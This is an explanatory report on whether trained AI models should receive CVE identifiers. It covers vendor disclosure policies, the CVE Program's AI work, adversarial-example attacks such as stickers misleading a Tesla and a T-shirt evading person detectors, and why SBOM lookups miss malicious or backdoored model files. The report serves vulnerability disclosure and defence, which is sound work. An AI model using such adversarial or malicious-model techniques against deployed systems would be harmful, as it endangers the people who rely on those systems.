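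The comparison with a database also works less well for downloadable models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit queries, watch for attacks and filter the output. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those protections. NVIDIA's recommended system-level protections include differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. But developers usually apply it during training, so it changes the weights and not the application around them.

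### What happens when a supplier refuses

Under the CVE program's "right of first refusal," a CNA gets the first chance to assign an ID. For a flaw in a commercial model, that chance usually goes to the company that trained the model, if that company is a CNA.

OpenAI's policy, published on November 20, 2025, covers security flaws that could compromise the company's systems, its data or the software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes problems with a model's behavior or content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around the company's usage policies. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate safety channels.

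It is less clear how the policy applies to memorized data. A model that reveals private training data is exhibiting a behavior but also compromising confidentiality, and the policy does not mention this case. Even if a report of such a leak is in scope, it might not lead to a CVE ID, because OpenAI generally does not reserve IDs for flaws on its own servers. It assigns them mainly for flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, and only if the flaws are exploitable and important.

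The reason for this approach to servers is that when a company repairs its own server, its customers have nothing to install, so a scanner's warning would be of little use to them. But under the CVE rules, CNAs SHOULD also disclose flaws that could cause significant harm and assign IDs to them, even if nobody else has to act. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) reported in December that Google and Microsoft publish some records for cloud flaws that require no action from users. Such records carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product exists only as a hosted service.

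A supplier's refusal is not final. What happens next depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- **If it is public,** a Root (an organization that oversees a group of CNAs) MUST decide whether a vulnerability exists. This applies if the supplier refuses, does not answer within 72 hours, or has stated in advance that it will not assign. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it MUST direct another suitable CNA or a CNA of last resort to assign an ID, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.
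- **If it is not public,** the next step depends on the supplier's reason. If the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists, the person who asked for the ID MUST go through the dispute process. If the supplier agrees that there is a vulnerability but will not assign an ID, the person MAY ask a CNA of last resort without opening a dispute.

A researcher with a public, reproducible example of a model leaking private data could therefore request a CVE ID despite OpenAI's policy, but the Root could still agree with OpenAI that the leak is not a vulnerability.

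MITRE, one of the CNAs of last resort, notes that disputes are common when a supplier assigns IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. It gives requests arising from these disputes no priority over others in its queue. It also tries to cover many flaws rather than add a severity score and weakness type to each, so a successful request may produce only a basic record. If the supplier later challenges the record, the CVE Program can mark it as disputed and must then include an explanation.

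### Anthropic's scope as a CNA

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. According to Callahan, Anthropic can assign IDs only to flaws in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. That scope does not include the many flaws its models find in other companies' software, although the headline suggests it does.

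This wording neither includes nor excludes flaws in the weights of a Claude model. Anthropic's policy for its bug bounty program, which pays people who report flaws, explicitly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. The policy shows that Anthropic, like OpenAI, handles model behavior separately from ordinary security flaws, although it does not determine which flaws get CVE IDs.

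Product names in existing records can also mislead. GCVE's list of product names includes `cpe:2.3:a:anthropic:claude`, which looks like the name of a model. The vulnerability listed under it, CVE-2026-22561, is a flaw in the Windows installer for the Claude application.

### The CVE Program's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working on guidance for AI since 2024. In August of that year, it decided to draft a charter for its AI Working Group, which grew out of informal meetings, so that its Board could vote on the group (CVE Program, 2024). By December the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey about which AI problems should qualify for CVE IDs. One Board member warned that, without clear guidelines, other organizations might define the scope of AI-related CVEs inconsistently.

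Some companies wanted the program to take on a larger role. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for building new AI vulnerability standards into existing systems such as the CVE Program, so that AI security develops alongside ordinary cybersecurity. Most IDs could still go to applications under this approach, but the program would have more room to adapt to AI than under NVIDIA's position.

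In January 2025, the group was drafting a document on the program's position, which the Board would review before the program sent guidance to CNAs. By June, the document had become a playbook for sorting reports and assigning IDs. The group had also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs for its work with the maintainers of CWE and the CVSS severity score.

The group presented a draft of the playbook to the Board on October 1, 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the draft was for organizations that release products with AI features and covered problems such as prompt injection and unsafe deserialization of models. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. That leaves open what a CNA should do about the rest. The Board asked for precise guidance on how to tell a vulnerability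 from a weakness or an exploit, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook as of early December 2026. CNAs wanted more help, and after a workshop in October 2025, CVE Program minutes listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the topics that needed deeper coverage. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, which came out ten months later, still has no section on models.

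### The 2026 pilot for AI companies

The program's best-known AI initiative of 2026 concerns vulnerabilities that AI systems find in ordinary software, rather than flaws in AI models. The number of these vulnerabilities has grown quickly. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of fixes for 629 of the vulnerabilities.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign IDs to some of the flaws they discover. It runs for six months, and the program will then decide whether to continue it. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have people check the findings, and identify each product by a repository or download.

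Participants cannot assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA. For other products, they must tell the supplier that it can choose a different CNA, and may assign an ID if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours. An AI company that found a flaw in OpenAI's software would therefore still have to go through OpenAI.

The same distinction applies to the forum on AI and vulnerabilities that the CVE Program (2026) held on July 30. More than 700 people registered, and the speakers discussed the growing number of reports, false positives and the strain on volunteer developers. The published notes do not cover whether a trained model should have its own CVE IDs.

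## What would change if trained models were given CVE identifiers?

A CVE ID would give security teams and machine learning researchers a shared name for a flaw in a model, and a place to attach advice about it. But many of these flaws would have no patch, and scanners would rarely find the affected systems. In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered two thought experiments, one in which a flaw in a learning algorithm gets a CVE ID and one in which a flaw in particular trained models does. They followed each case from discovery of the flaw to the response, and made no firm recommendation for or against assigning the IDs.

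### A flaw in a learning algorithm

The first experiment starts from a real notice, VU#425163. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University team that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published it on March 19, 2020, with its own ID number but no CVE ID.

The notice concerns gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. A loss function measures how far a model's answers are from the correct ones, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss. The result is a model f with fitted parameters θ̂ that gives each input x a label y, so that f(θ̂, x) = y. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can then find another input, x′, for which:

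‖x′ − x‖ < ε, but f(θ̂, x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here ε is a small limit on how much the input can change. For example, x might be a photo of one person, and x′ the same photo with its pixels altered slightly so that the model labels it as someone else. An attacker with a copy of the model can find x′ by a procedure much like training, but it adjusts the input instead of the parameters. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

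The notice gives examples from speech recognition, face recognition and driving. In the driving example, stickers on a closed test road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

Small changes to an input are convenient to study mathematically, but Spring and colleagues doubt that real attackers would limit themselves to them. Someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, adds that published attacks often ignore obstacles such as varied lighting, noisy data and redundant sensors. It recommends that people who disclose these flaws try harder to supply working exploits. The notice is therefore good evidence that the flaw is widespread, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could use it.

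### A flaw in two trained models

For the second experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined a CVE record, which they call "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt with a pattern designed by Xu and colleagues. The pattern stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from recognizing the wearer as a person. Both detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of labeled images.

Trained models fit the CVE catalog better than algorithms do. They can have a publisher and a version, and some stay in use for years. The YOLOv2 models, for instance, had been available since 2016. But Xu and colleagues had not specified which copies they attacked, so Spring and colleagues had to pick two likely candidates, the versions distributed with the software packages torchvision and darknet. A CNA would need to identify the attacked copies before it could say which products the record covers.

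### Why the severity score comes to 10.0

CVSS asks the scorer to assume a "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues tried this on VU#425163 with version 3.1:

| Metric | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker could submit inputs remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | An attacker could automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | Some systems accept inputs from anyone |
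| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | A fooled model can misdirect the car or robot that contains it |
| Confidentiality | None | They left this out of the worst case |
| Integrity | High | The model gives the answer the attacker wants |
| Availability | High | A car could crash |

The first four ratings give about 3.89 points for ease of exploitation, and the other four give about 5.76 for impact. Because the scope has changed, the formula multiplies the total by 1.08 to get about 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0. With an unchanged scope, the score would be 9.1, the same as the Apache flaw described earlier.

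These ratings depend on the car the scorer imagined. Suppose the same algorithm, with the same flaw, instead trained a phone app that sorts vacation photos, and the attacker had to persuade the user to open an altered picture. A scorer could reasonably choose local access, required user interaction, unchanged scope and a low impact on integrity alone, which gives a score of 3.3.

Analysts know roughly what a web server does and who can connect to it, so they can agree on a reasonable worst case. An algorithm or a general-purpose model could be used almost anywhere, so its worst case is usually disastrous. For this reason, Spring and colleagues expected CVE-tee, and most other records for trained models, to score above 9.0. With most scores that high, a security team could not use them to decide which model to deal with first.

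Spring and colleagues suspect that the problem is CVSS, which people who work with medical devices and industrial control systems already complain about. They suggest a scheme in which each organization sets priorities based on its own situation. CERT/CC had left the severity fields in its notice blank.

### What the identifiers would cost

According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its developers had defended it. If models were given CVE identifiers, every machine learning system would therefore be released with open CVE records. They saw some benefit in this, since the records would warn people to think carefully before using a model where security matters.

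The records would also stay open, because nobody could offer a patch. CERT/CC's notice, last updated in June 2020, lists no specific practical solution. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which means adding deliberately altered inputs to the training data. This makes attacks much harder but not impossible. CERT/CC also advises protecting the model with other security measures, as with any software. Some proposed defenses clean up the input or hide the gradient of the loss, but these fail once the attacker knows about them.

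If trained models were given CVE identifiers, organizations whose policies require them to fix every known CVE promptly would have no patch to install. Their staff would have to stop using the model or get an exception to the policy. If every model had an open CVE record, exceptions would soon become routine.

Derived models and new implementations would add more records. Faster R-CNN came out first in MATLAB and later in Python, and its success led to implementations in PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and other frameworks. Many more model files trained on COCO are available to download. Some of these models might be similar enough to share an ID, but somebody would have to find them all and decide which ones.

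Even a complete set of records might have little effect. Companies rarely reveal which algorithms or models their products contain, and many organizations do not list models among their own assets. Spring and colleagues did not expect a simple scan to find the affected systems, so staff would have to annotate their inventories largely by hand. The researchers considered it possible that nobody would ever connect the IDs to a deployed system.

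They also feared that researchers who saw a CVE ID as a black mark against their work would share fewer models. This remains speculation, because IDs for published models are too rare for anyone to have observed the effect.

### What the identifiers would help with

Much of the case for identifiers is that they would help machine learning researchers and security teams communicate. Spring and colleagues use the historian Peter Galison's term "trading zone" for a place where groups with different vocabularies can still exchange things of value. Machine learning researchers had studied adversarial inputs for about 15 years, but much of their knowledge was not reaching the people who ran the affected systems. A CVE ID would put a flaw into a form that security teams already use to organize their work. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper from Stanford,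 likewise argues that applying ordinary disclosure policies to machine learning would make organizations more aware of its flaws.

Identifiers might also encourage researchers to notify suppliers before publishing, though a CVE ID would not by itself oblige anyone to wait for a fix. Security researchers usually tell the supplier first and allow time for a fix, whereas machine learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues predicted that the two customs would clash, and were unsure whether academics under pressure to publish would agree to wait.

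It is also hard to know whom to notify about a general flaw. CERT/CC notified no vendors about VU#425163 because the notice describes no specific product. CVE-tee would at least point to the people who maintain the two models, although nobody has a list of the products that use them.

Model developers may now be easier to approach than other AI companies. Piao and colleagues classed 16% of AI vendors, generally model providers, as "proactive", meaning that their disclosure policies specify which AI problems are in or out of scope. Another 44%, often companies that build applications on generative AI, did not mention AI. The remaining 39% dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. A researcher could therefore get a clear answer from a model's developer but none from the companies that built products on it.

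The strongest benefit is more specific advice. A record for gradient descent could include only general advice to consider changing the sensor, the surroundings or the software around the model. A record for CVE-tee could list measures against a printed pattern. A site could require uniforms, enforced by guards, or switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images. To fool the infrared system, an attacker would need clothing with a misleading heat pattern, which is much harder to make than a printed shirt. An organization could take either measure without waiting for a better model.

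### Face ID as a possible precedent

Spring and colleagues point out that a trained model may already have received a CVE ID. In 2019, a researcher at Ant-Financial's Light-Year Security Lab reported that a 3D replica of an iPhone owner's face could unlock the phone through Face ID. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists the flaw as CVE-2019-8760 and states that Apple addressed it "by improving Face ID machine learning models."

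The record for CVE-2019-8760 shows that a developer can treat a model's mistake as a vulnerability and fix it by changing the model. But it lists the affected product as the iPhone's operating system. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), a copy of the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as those before iOS 13.0 and the weakness as CWE-287, a general entry for faulty authentication. An ordinary scanner can therefore find the flaw from the phone's iOS version, without any information about the model.

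The severity score of 6.8, or "medium", is also much more believable. In the NVD's ratings, which are included in CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019), the attacker needs physical access to the phone and the scope is unchanged. The NVD's analysts could rate the flaw this way because they knew what the model was for.

Improving the models once did not end the problem. NIST's *CVE-2021-30863 Detail* describes nearly the same attack, which Apple addressed in iOS 15 by improving its anti-spoofing models. NIST's *CVE-2023-41069* (2024) covers a third case, fixed in iOS 17. "Fixed" in these records probably means that the reported replicas no longer worked, not that every possible replica would fail. The records are still useful because each one lists a version that owners can install.

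Apple controlled both the Face ID model and the phone around it, and could deliver the improved model in a normal software update. The publisher of a downloadable detector lacks these advantages. Face ID is therefore a good precedent for models inside a single product, but a weaker one for weights that anyone can download and reuse.

### Why some analysts preferred a CWE entry

Spring and colleagues also checked VU#425163 against the 2020 CVE rules and concluded that it deserved an ID. One rule covered violations of a product's security policy, and they suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could count as such a policy. For example, if a system should miss no more than 1% of intruders, an attacker who chooses inputs that it always misses has violated the policy.

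The number of IDs depended, as it does under the current rules, on whether there was a secure way to use the algorithm. Computer arithmetic with decimal fractions has known errors, but programmers can handle them safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules called for a single ID covering every affected product. If someone found a reliable defense, each model that lacked it could need a separate ID.

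CERT/CC's analysts were divided over VU#425163. Several thought that it and similar problems belonged in a list of weaknesses such as CWE. One reason was that nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier could confirm the flaw or take responsibility for fixing it. Another was that some models never receive input from an attacker, so a model trained with gradient descent may not be exploitable. The analysts also knew that many organizations must fix anything with a CVE ID, but the only known remedy was to add protection around the model.

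These are good reasons not to give an algorithm an ID, but they apply less well to CVE-tee. A published model usually has someone responsible for it, and Xu and colleagues demonstrated an attack. The concern about mandatory fixes applies equally to both.

CWE already had a suitable entry for the general problem, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle altered inputs. Spring and colleagues compared CWE with Kumar and colleagues' list of 11 deliberate attacks on machine learning and concluded that CWE needed at least ten more entries. CWE's AI working group now reviews proposed entries in a GitHub repository, according to Robust Intelligence (2024).

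Searching by product name finds a CWE entry only if a CVE record for that product cites it. The general susceptibility of neural networks to attack could therefore have a CWE entry, and a demonstrated attack on an identifiable model could have a CVE record that cites that entry. Experts had not agreed on such a division by January 2025, when the CVE Program (2025) called the results of its AI Working Group's survey on assigning IDs "surprisingly mixed".

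### How many records there would be

Spring and colleagues estimated that IDs for trained models would add no more than several hundred records a year, compared with the 20,000 that CNAs assigned in 2019. This estimate is hard to reconcile with their claims that every released model has open records and that models need several orders of magnitude more IDs than algorithms.

The estimate looks more plausible if each record represents a published attack. Spring and colleagues cite a tracker that listed over 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2014, or about 300 a year. One record per paper would put the total in the range they gave, although they do not say they calculated it this way.

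The number of public models has since grown much larger. Nguyen and colleagues found 687,653 active models on Hugging Face alone. By comparison, there were 48,171 CVEs in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

| Counting rule | Records | Compared with all CVEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One per published attack, at the pace of 2014 to 2020 | About 300 a year | 0.6% |
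| One for every hundredth active model | About 6,900 | 14% |
| One for every active model | About 688,000 | 14 times as many |

The last two rows are one-time backlogs, and new models would add to them every year. Under the last rule, the backlog would be more than twice as large as the CVE catalog was in March 2026. The estimate of several hundred could still hold if CNAs required a demonstrated attack and let derived models share an ID. It is clearly too low if any model trained by gradient descent qualifies for one.

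CNAs are also busier than they were in 2020. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum on AI reported that their work on vulnerabilities had increased sharply, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Any rule that produced thousands of records for flaws with no fix would leave CNAs less time for flaws that have one.

### What has changed since 2020

Vulnerabilities in models are still hard to score, because the same downloadable model can end up in a photo app or a car. Reporting and coordination have become easier in practice. Spring and colleagues had suggested a dedicated response team for open-source machine learning, and Carnegie Mellon University later founded AISIRT, which analyzes and responds to AI security incidents in general.

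Spring and Householder have continued to argue for bringing AI into ordinary security practice. Spring had moved to CISA by 2023. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and Spring, describes AI as "a type of software system" whose makers should attend to security from planning to the end of its life. *CVD for AI/ML*, which Householder posted on GitHub as ahouseholder (2024), proposed that CERT/CC's disclosure guide cover AI and build on the 2020 paper. He later reported that the team had written a white paper on its experience with AI disclosures and could work it into the guide.

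CERT/CC can now also receive reports through FLARE-AI, an open-source platform described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw, and the platform turns it into a machine-readable report that they can send to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. CERT/CC and AISIRT then review the report and, if it warrants action, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies.

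This addresses a problem in both thought experiments, where the person who finds a flaw does not know who else has it. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that houses CERT/CC, points out that people who report a problem in one model are not checking whether other vendors' products share it. She says CERT/CC can alert those vendors and their users by issuing CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. The announcement does not specify whether such an ID would identify the model itself or only the products built on it.

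## Why does an SBOM lookup find so little about a model?

An SBOM lookup rarely works for a model because few vulnerability records name one and models lack the stable names and ordered versions that the lookup needs. It usually works for the libraries around the model, though with errors.

### Looking up one application

Suppose the company that sorts its email with a downloaded model uses PyTorch 2.5.1 as its application's framework and vLLM 0.7.3 to serve the model, which means running it and answering requests from other programs. The model, an invented one called mail-sorter, is a derived model. An account named example-org trained a public base model further on sorted emails and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as a pickle file.

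The company's SBOM gives a purl for each component. The first two come from PyPI, the main public site for Python packages.

| Component | SBOM entry | Flaws that a lookup can return |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` | CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747 |
| vLLM | `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.7.3` | CVE-2026-41523 |
| mail-sorter | `pkg:huggingface/example-org/mail-sorter@7d1e…` | None |

The flaws in the table are examples, and a real scan of the two libraries could return more.

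To check PyTorch, the scanner can query OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, with `{"package": {"purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1"}}`. OSV finds the records for the PyPI package `torch` and compares version numbers. One of these records, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), copies GitHub's advisory for CVE-2025-32434 and covers every version before 2.6.0. Version 2.5.1 therefore matches, and the company learns that it should upgrade to 2.6.0 or later.

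The flaw is in `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that reads a saved model. Because pickle files can run code, the option `weights_only=True` is meant to restrict the function to reading weights. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run commands on the computer that loaded it, even with this option, which PyTorch's documentation had treated as safe. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists GitHub's severity score of 9.3, or "critical".

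For vLLM, the scanner can search the NVD for the CPE name `vllm:vllm`. It finds CVE-2026-41523, which affects versions before 0.22.0. It correctly leaves out CVE-2026-22807 because the company's copy is older than version 0.10.1, where that flaw first appeared according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*.

The query for mail-sorter returns nothing. It would also return nothing if example-org had planted a backdoor in the weights.

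### Records that name the loader

The lookup returns nothing mainly because nobody has published a record for mail-sorter. Even when an attack requires a malicious model, the record normally names the software that opens the model, as with the Transformers flaw CVE-2024-3568 described earlier.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes an attacker who publishes a malicious model on Hugging Face. A vLLM server that loads the model can run the attacker's code. vLLM's developers had written the security check at this step as an assertion, a kind of test that Python skips in "optimized" mode, so servers running in that mode had no check.

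A newer flaw in Transformers is similar. Setting `trust_remote_code=False` should stop the library from running any code that comes with a model. But for LightGlue models, version 5.2.0 took this setting's value from a configuration file in the model's own repository, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*. An attacker could turn the setting on in that file even though the user had turned it off.

A list of malicious models would soon be out of date, because attackers can upload new ones. If mail-sorter were malicious, a company running a fully updated vLLM would get no warning about the model from its SBOM lookup.

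### Several names for one package

Sometimes a record exists, but under a different name from the one in the SBOM. The PyTorch project's package on PyPI is called `torch`. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2025-32434 uses that name, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) files the flaw under `pytorch`. GitLab's page also listed no solution in May 2026, although version 2.6.0 fixes the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* tracks the flaw in Debian's own package, which has its own version numbers. OSV has another entry, generated from the CVE record, that uses a CPE name.

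| Source | Product name | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's advisory | `pkg:pypi/torch` | Before 2.6.0 |
| OSV's entry from the CVE record | `linuxfoundation:pytorch` | A range of commits (saved states of the source code) |
| GitLab | `pypi/pytorch` | Up to 2.5.1 |
| Debian | `pytorch` | 1.13.1+dfsg-4, in the release called bookworm |

A scanner that does not treat all of these names as the same project can miss the flaw.

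This is a real risk with CVE-2026-24747, a later flaw in the same `weights_only` option. A malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), another copy of a GitHub advisory, listed the affected package as `pytorch` as of May 30, 2026. PyPI has a package with that name, but the advisory lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. An installation of `torch` 2.5.1 would not match the advisory.

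A separate record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), comes from the Python community's database and correctly lists `torch`. It covers versions 1.0.0 through 2.9.1, with a fix in 2.10.0. A scanner that checked only GitHub's advisories, and not this database, would miss the flaw. A company that had upgraded to PyTorch 2.6.0 to fix the first flaw could then remain exposed without knowing it, because that version still has the second.

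### Commit hashes instead of version numbers

The purl scheme has a type for models on Hugging Face, written `pkg:huggingface/account/model@version`. The version is a commit hash, a 40-character code for one saved state of the model's repository. Git, the version-control system Hugging Face uses, computes the hash from the repository's contents and history.

A commit hash identifies a model's files precisely, but unlike a version number, it doesn't show whether one version is older than another. A scanner can tell that vLLM 0.7.3 came before 0.22.0, but if it has only the hashes 7d1e… and b04c… for a model, it can't tell whether a record covering "all versions before b04c…" applies to 7d1e….

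Some software records have the same problem. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630* describes a flaw in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The flaw is in the code that reads GGUF, a common format for model files. The description gives the commit that fixes it, 26a48ad6…, but no version number. To tell whether an installed copy has the fix, a scanner has to identify the commit the copy came from and then search llama.cpp's history.

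A scanner could in principle do this for mail-sorter too. The record would give the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it, and the scanner would check whether the company's copy fell between them. But the history of a model repository is harder to interpret. One commit may only correct a typo in the description, while the next replaces every weight. And if someone trains mail-sorter further and uploads the result to a new repository, that repository has its own history, so the range in the record would not cover the new model.

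The company may not even know which commit it has. Unless a programmer specifies one, Transformers downloads the latest commit on the repository's main branch. Two servers set up a month apart could have different weights under the same model name.

### Copies under new names

Anyone can download mail-sorter and upload it from another account as inbox-helper. The files would be identical, but the purl would contain a different account and name, so a record for mail-sorter would not match the copy.

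Matching files by their cryptographic hash would solve this case, because identical files have identical hashes, but it fails once someone converts the model. Saving the same weights in safetensors, a format that cannot hold executable code, produces a file with a new hash. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the weights' values. The model on a company's server may be a converted copy in a folder called `/models/current`, with no record of where it came from.

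People mostly rename and convert models for ordinary reasons, but an attacker can do it to mislead. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists two such threats to models: lookalike names and "family confusion", in which someone obscures what a model derives from. Researchers can sometimes recognize a derived model by comparing its weights with those of the original, but an SBOM lookup does not compare weights.

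### Libraries inside other packages

The company's SBOM lists only PyTorch, vLLM and the model. But vLLM also needs Transformers, so installing vLLM installs Transformers too. If the SBOM tool reads only the list of packages that the company's programmers asked for, it will leave out Transformers, and the lookup will miss any flaws in it.

Containers make the lookup harder. A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and an SBOM may list it as a single component. The NVD's entry for CVE-2026-41523 includes Red Hat's data on its containers that hold vLLM. The first unaffected version of `rhaiis/vllm-cuda-rhel9` is 1782951012, a build number with no obvious connection to vLLM 0.22.0. The container names are also easy to confuse. Red Hat listed `rhaii/vllm-cpu-rhel9` as affected and `rhaiis/vllm-cpu-rhel9` as unaffected.

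Those names at least include "vLLM", but Red Hat's list for the Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, includes a container called `odh-training-cuda121-torch24-py311-rhel9`. That name has abbreviations for PyTorch and Python but nothing that refers to Transformers. To find the flaw, a scanner has to list the packages inside the container or use Red Hat's data, which link the container to the CVE record. Red Hat supplied these links for its own products, but a company that builds its own containers has to link them to CVE records itself.

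### Which loader opens which file

Even a correct match may not tell the company whether it is in danger. CVE-2025-32434 matters only if the application uses `torch.load` to open a file that an attacker could have made. Mail-sorter is a pickle file from a stranger, so the warning is relevant. If the company used a safetensors copy, it would not need `torch.load`, and the flaw would matter much less. The three SBOM entries could be the same either way, because they give the model's repository rather than the file the application loads, and many repositories hold the same model in several formats.

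Some flaws also depend on a combination of components. vLLM's developers tried to fix an earlier flaw by adding `weights_only=True` wherever vLLM called `torch.load`. That option did not work properly before PyTorch 2.6.0, so even with the fix, vLLM remained vulnerable on older versions of PyTorch, according to Corgea's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of vLLM's advisory.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a similar dependence in Transformers. The library's training code calls `torch.load` without the protective option, which is dangerous only with PyTorch versions below 2.6. If the company upgrades PyTorch to 2.6 or later without upgrading Transformers, the flaw is no longer exploitable, but a scanner that checks each component separately will keep reporting it.

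CVE-2026-41523 depends on the mode in which someone starts Python, and a list of packages does not include that. A supplier can publish a VEX statement, which declares whether a flaw affects a particular product, but somebody first has to find out how the product loads its models.

### What SPDX and CycloneDX can record

A more detailed inventory could solve some of these problems. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both support AI models. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile, with fields for details such as the model's type, training and limitations, and it can link a model to its training datasets. CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models and can attach a model card, which describes what the model is for, how it works and how well it performs.

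Nathanson and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, compared both formats with their own AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. AIRS has 41 fields, eight of them mandatory. Five of the mandatory fields identify the model by its name, location, version or commit, license and a hash of each file. The other three concern safe loading, such as which file formats the loader may open and what happened when it tried. The base model, quantization and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) are recommended fields.

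SPDX 3.0 covered the AIRS fields on identity and evaluation well, but CycloneDX 1.6 covered few of them beyond basic identity. Neither format had dedicated fields for the rules a loader should follow, the results of tests on a running model, or details such as adapters and the integrity of the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model).

The comparison probably understates how well CycloneDX works as an ordinary inventory, because AIRS is mainly a list of security checks. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) notes that CycloneDX can store file hashes and describe datasets as components, but still finds both formats lacking compared with its own proposal, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM).

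TAIBOM mainly adds a chain of signed links from the training data and training code to the weights, and from the weights to the inference code, the software that runs the finished model. Each piece of code has its own SBOM with any known CVEs. The company could use this record to see which version of PyTorch loads mail-sorter and to detect changes made to the weights after signing.

| Information | SPDX and CycloneDX | AIRS | TAIBOM |
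|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Supported | Mandatory for each file | Supported, with signatures |
| Training data | Can refer to datasets | Optional cutoff date only | Signed and versioned datasets |
| How the model loads | No dedicated field for loader rules | Mandatory loader rules and results | Link from weights to inference code |
| CVEs | Linked to packages | No dedicated field | Linked to training and inference code, and through it to models |

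TAIBOM does best in the comparison, which is unsurprising because Safronov and colleagues designed it and chose the four use cases. They also treat SPDX datasets as generic files, although Nathanson and colleagues mention a separate dataset profile in SPDX 3.0.

A link between a model and vulnerable training code does not show that the model is faulty. If someone trained mail-sorter with a vulnerable version of PyTorch, an attacker might have used the flaw to break into the training computer and alter the weights, but in most cases this won't have happened. TAIBOM can list all the models trained with that version, so investigators know which ones to check.

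These formats are only as useful as the information people enter in them. Before AIRS, Nathanson's team designed an AI-BOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. They found that filling it in by hand would take too much work at scale, and that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. When they completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many of the requested details were unpublished or could not be confirmed. They suggested allowing "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

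This was one team's experience with one well-known family of models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is across models. It does help explain why AIRS has so little on training data. The team chose to focus on what a user can check from the model itself, such as file hashes. The company could compute those for mail-sorter in a few minutes, but it would have to rely on example-org's claims about the base model and the training emails.

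More fields would help the company understand its own system, but the CVE lookup would still find nothing, because even a complete AIRS entry for mail-sorter would have no CVE record to match.

### What the NVD stopped doing in April 2026

For the libraries, the lookup also depends on someone adding machine-readable product names to the records. NIST used to aim to do this for every CVE in the NVD, but it could not keep up with the number of new ones. It enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than a year before.

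Since April 15, 2026, it has given priority to three groups of CVEs, which Security Magazine lists:

- flaws in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined under a presidential order, Executive Order 14028

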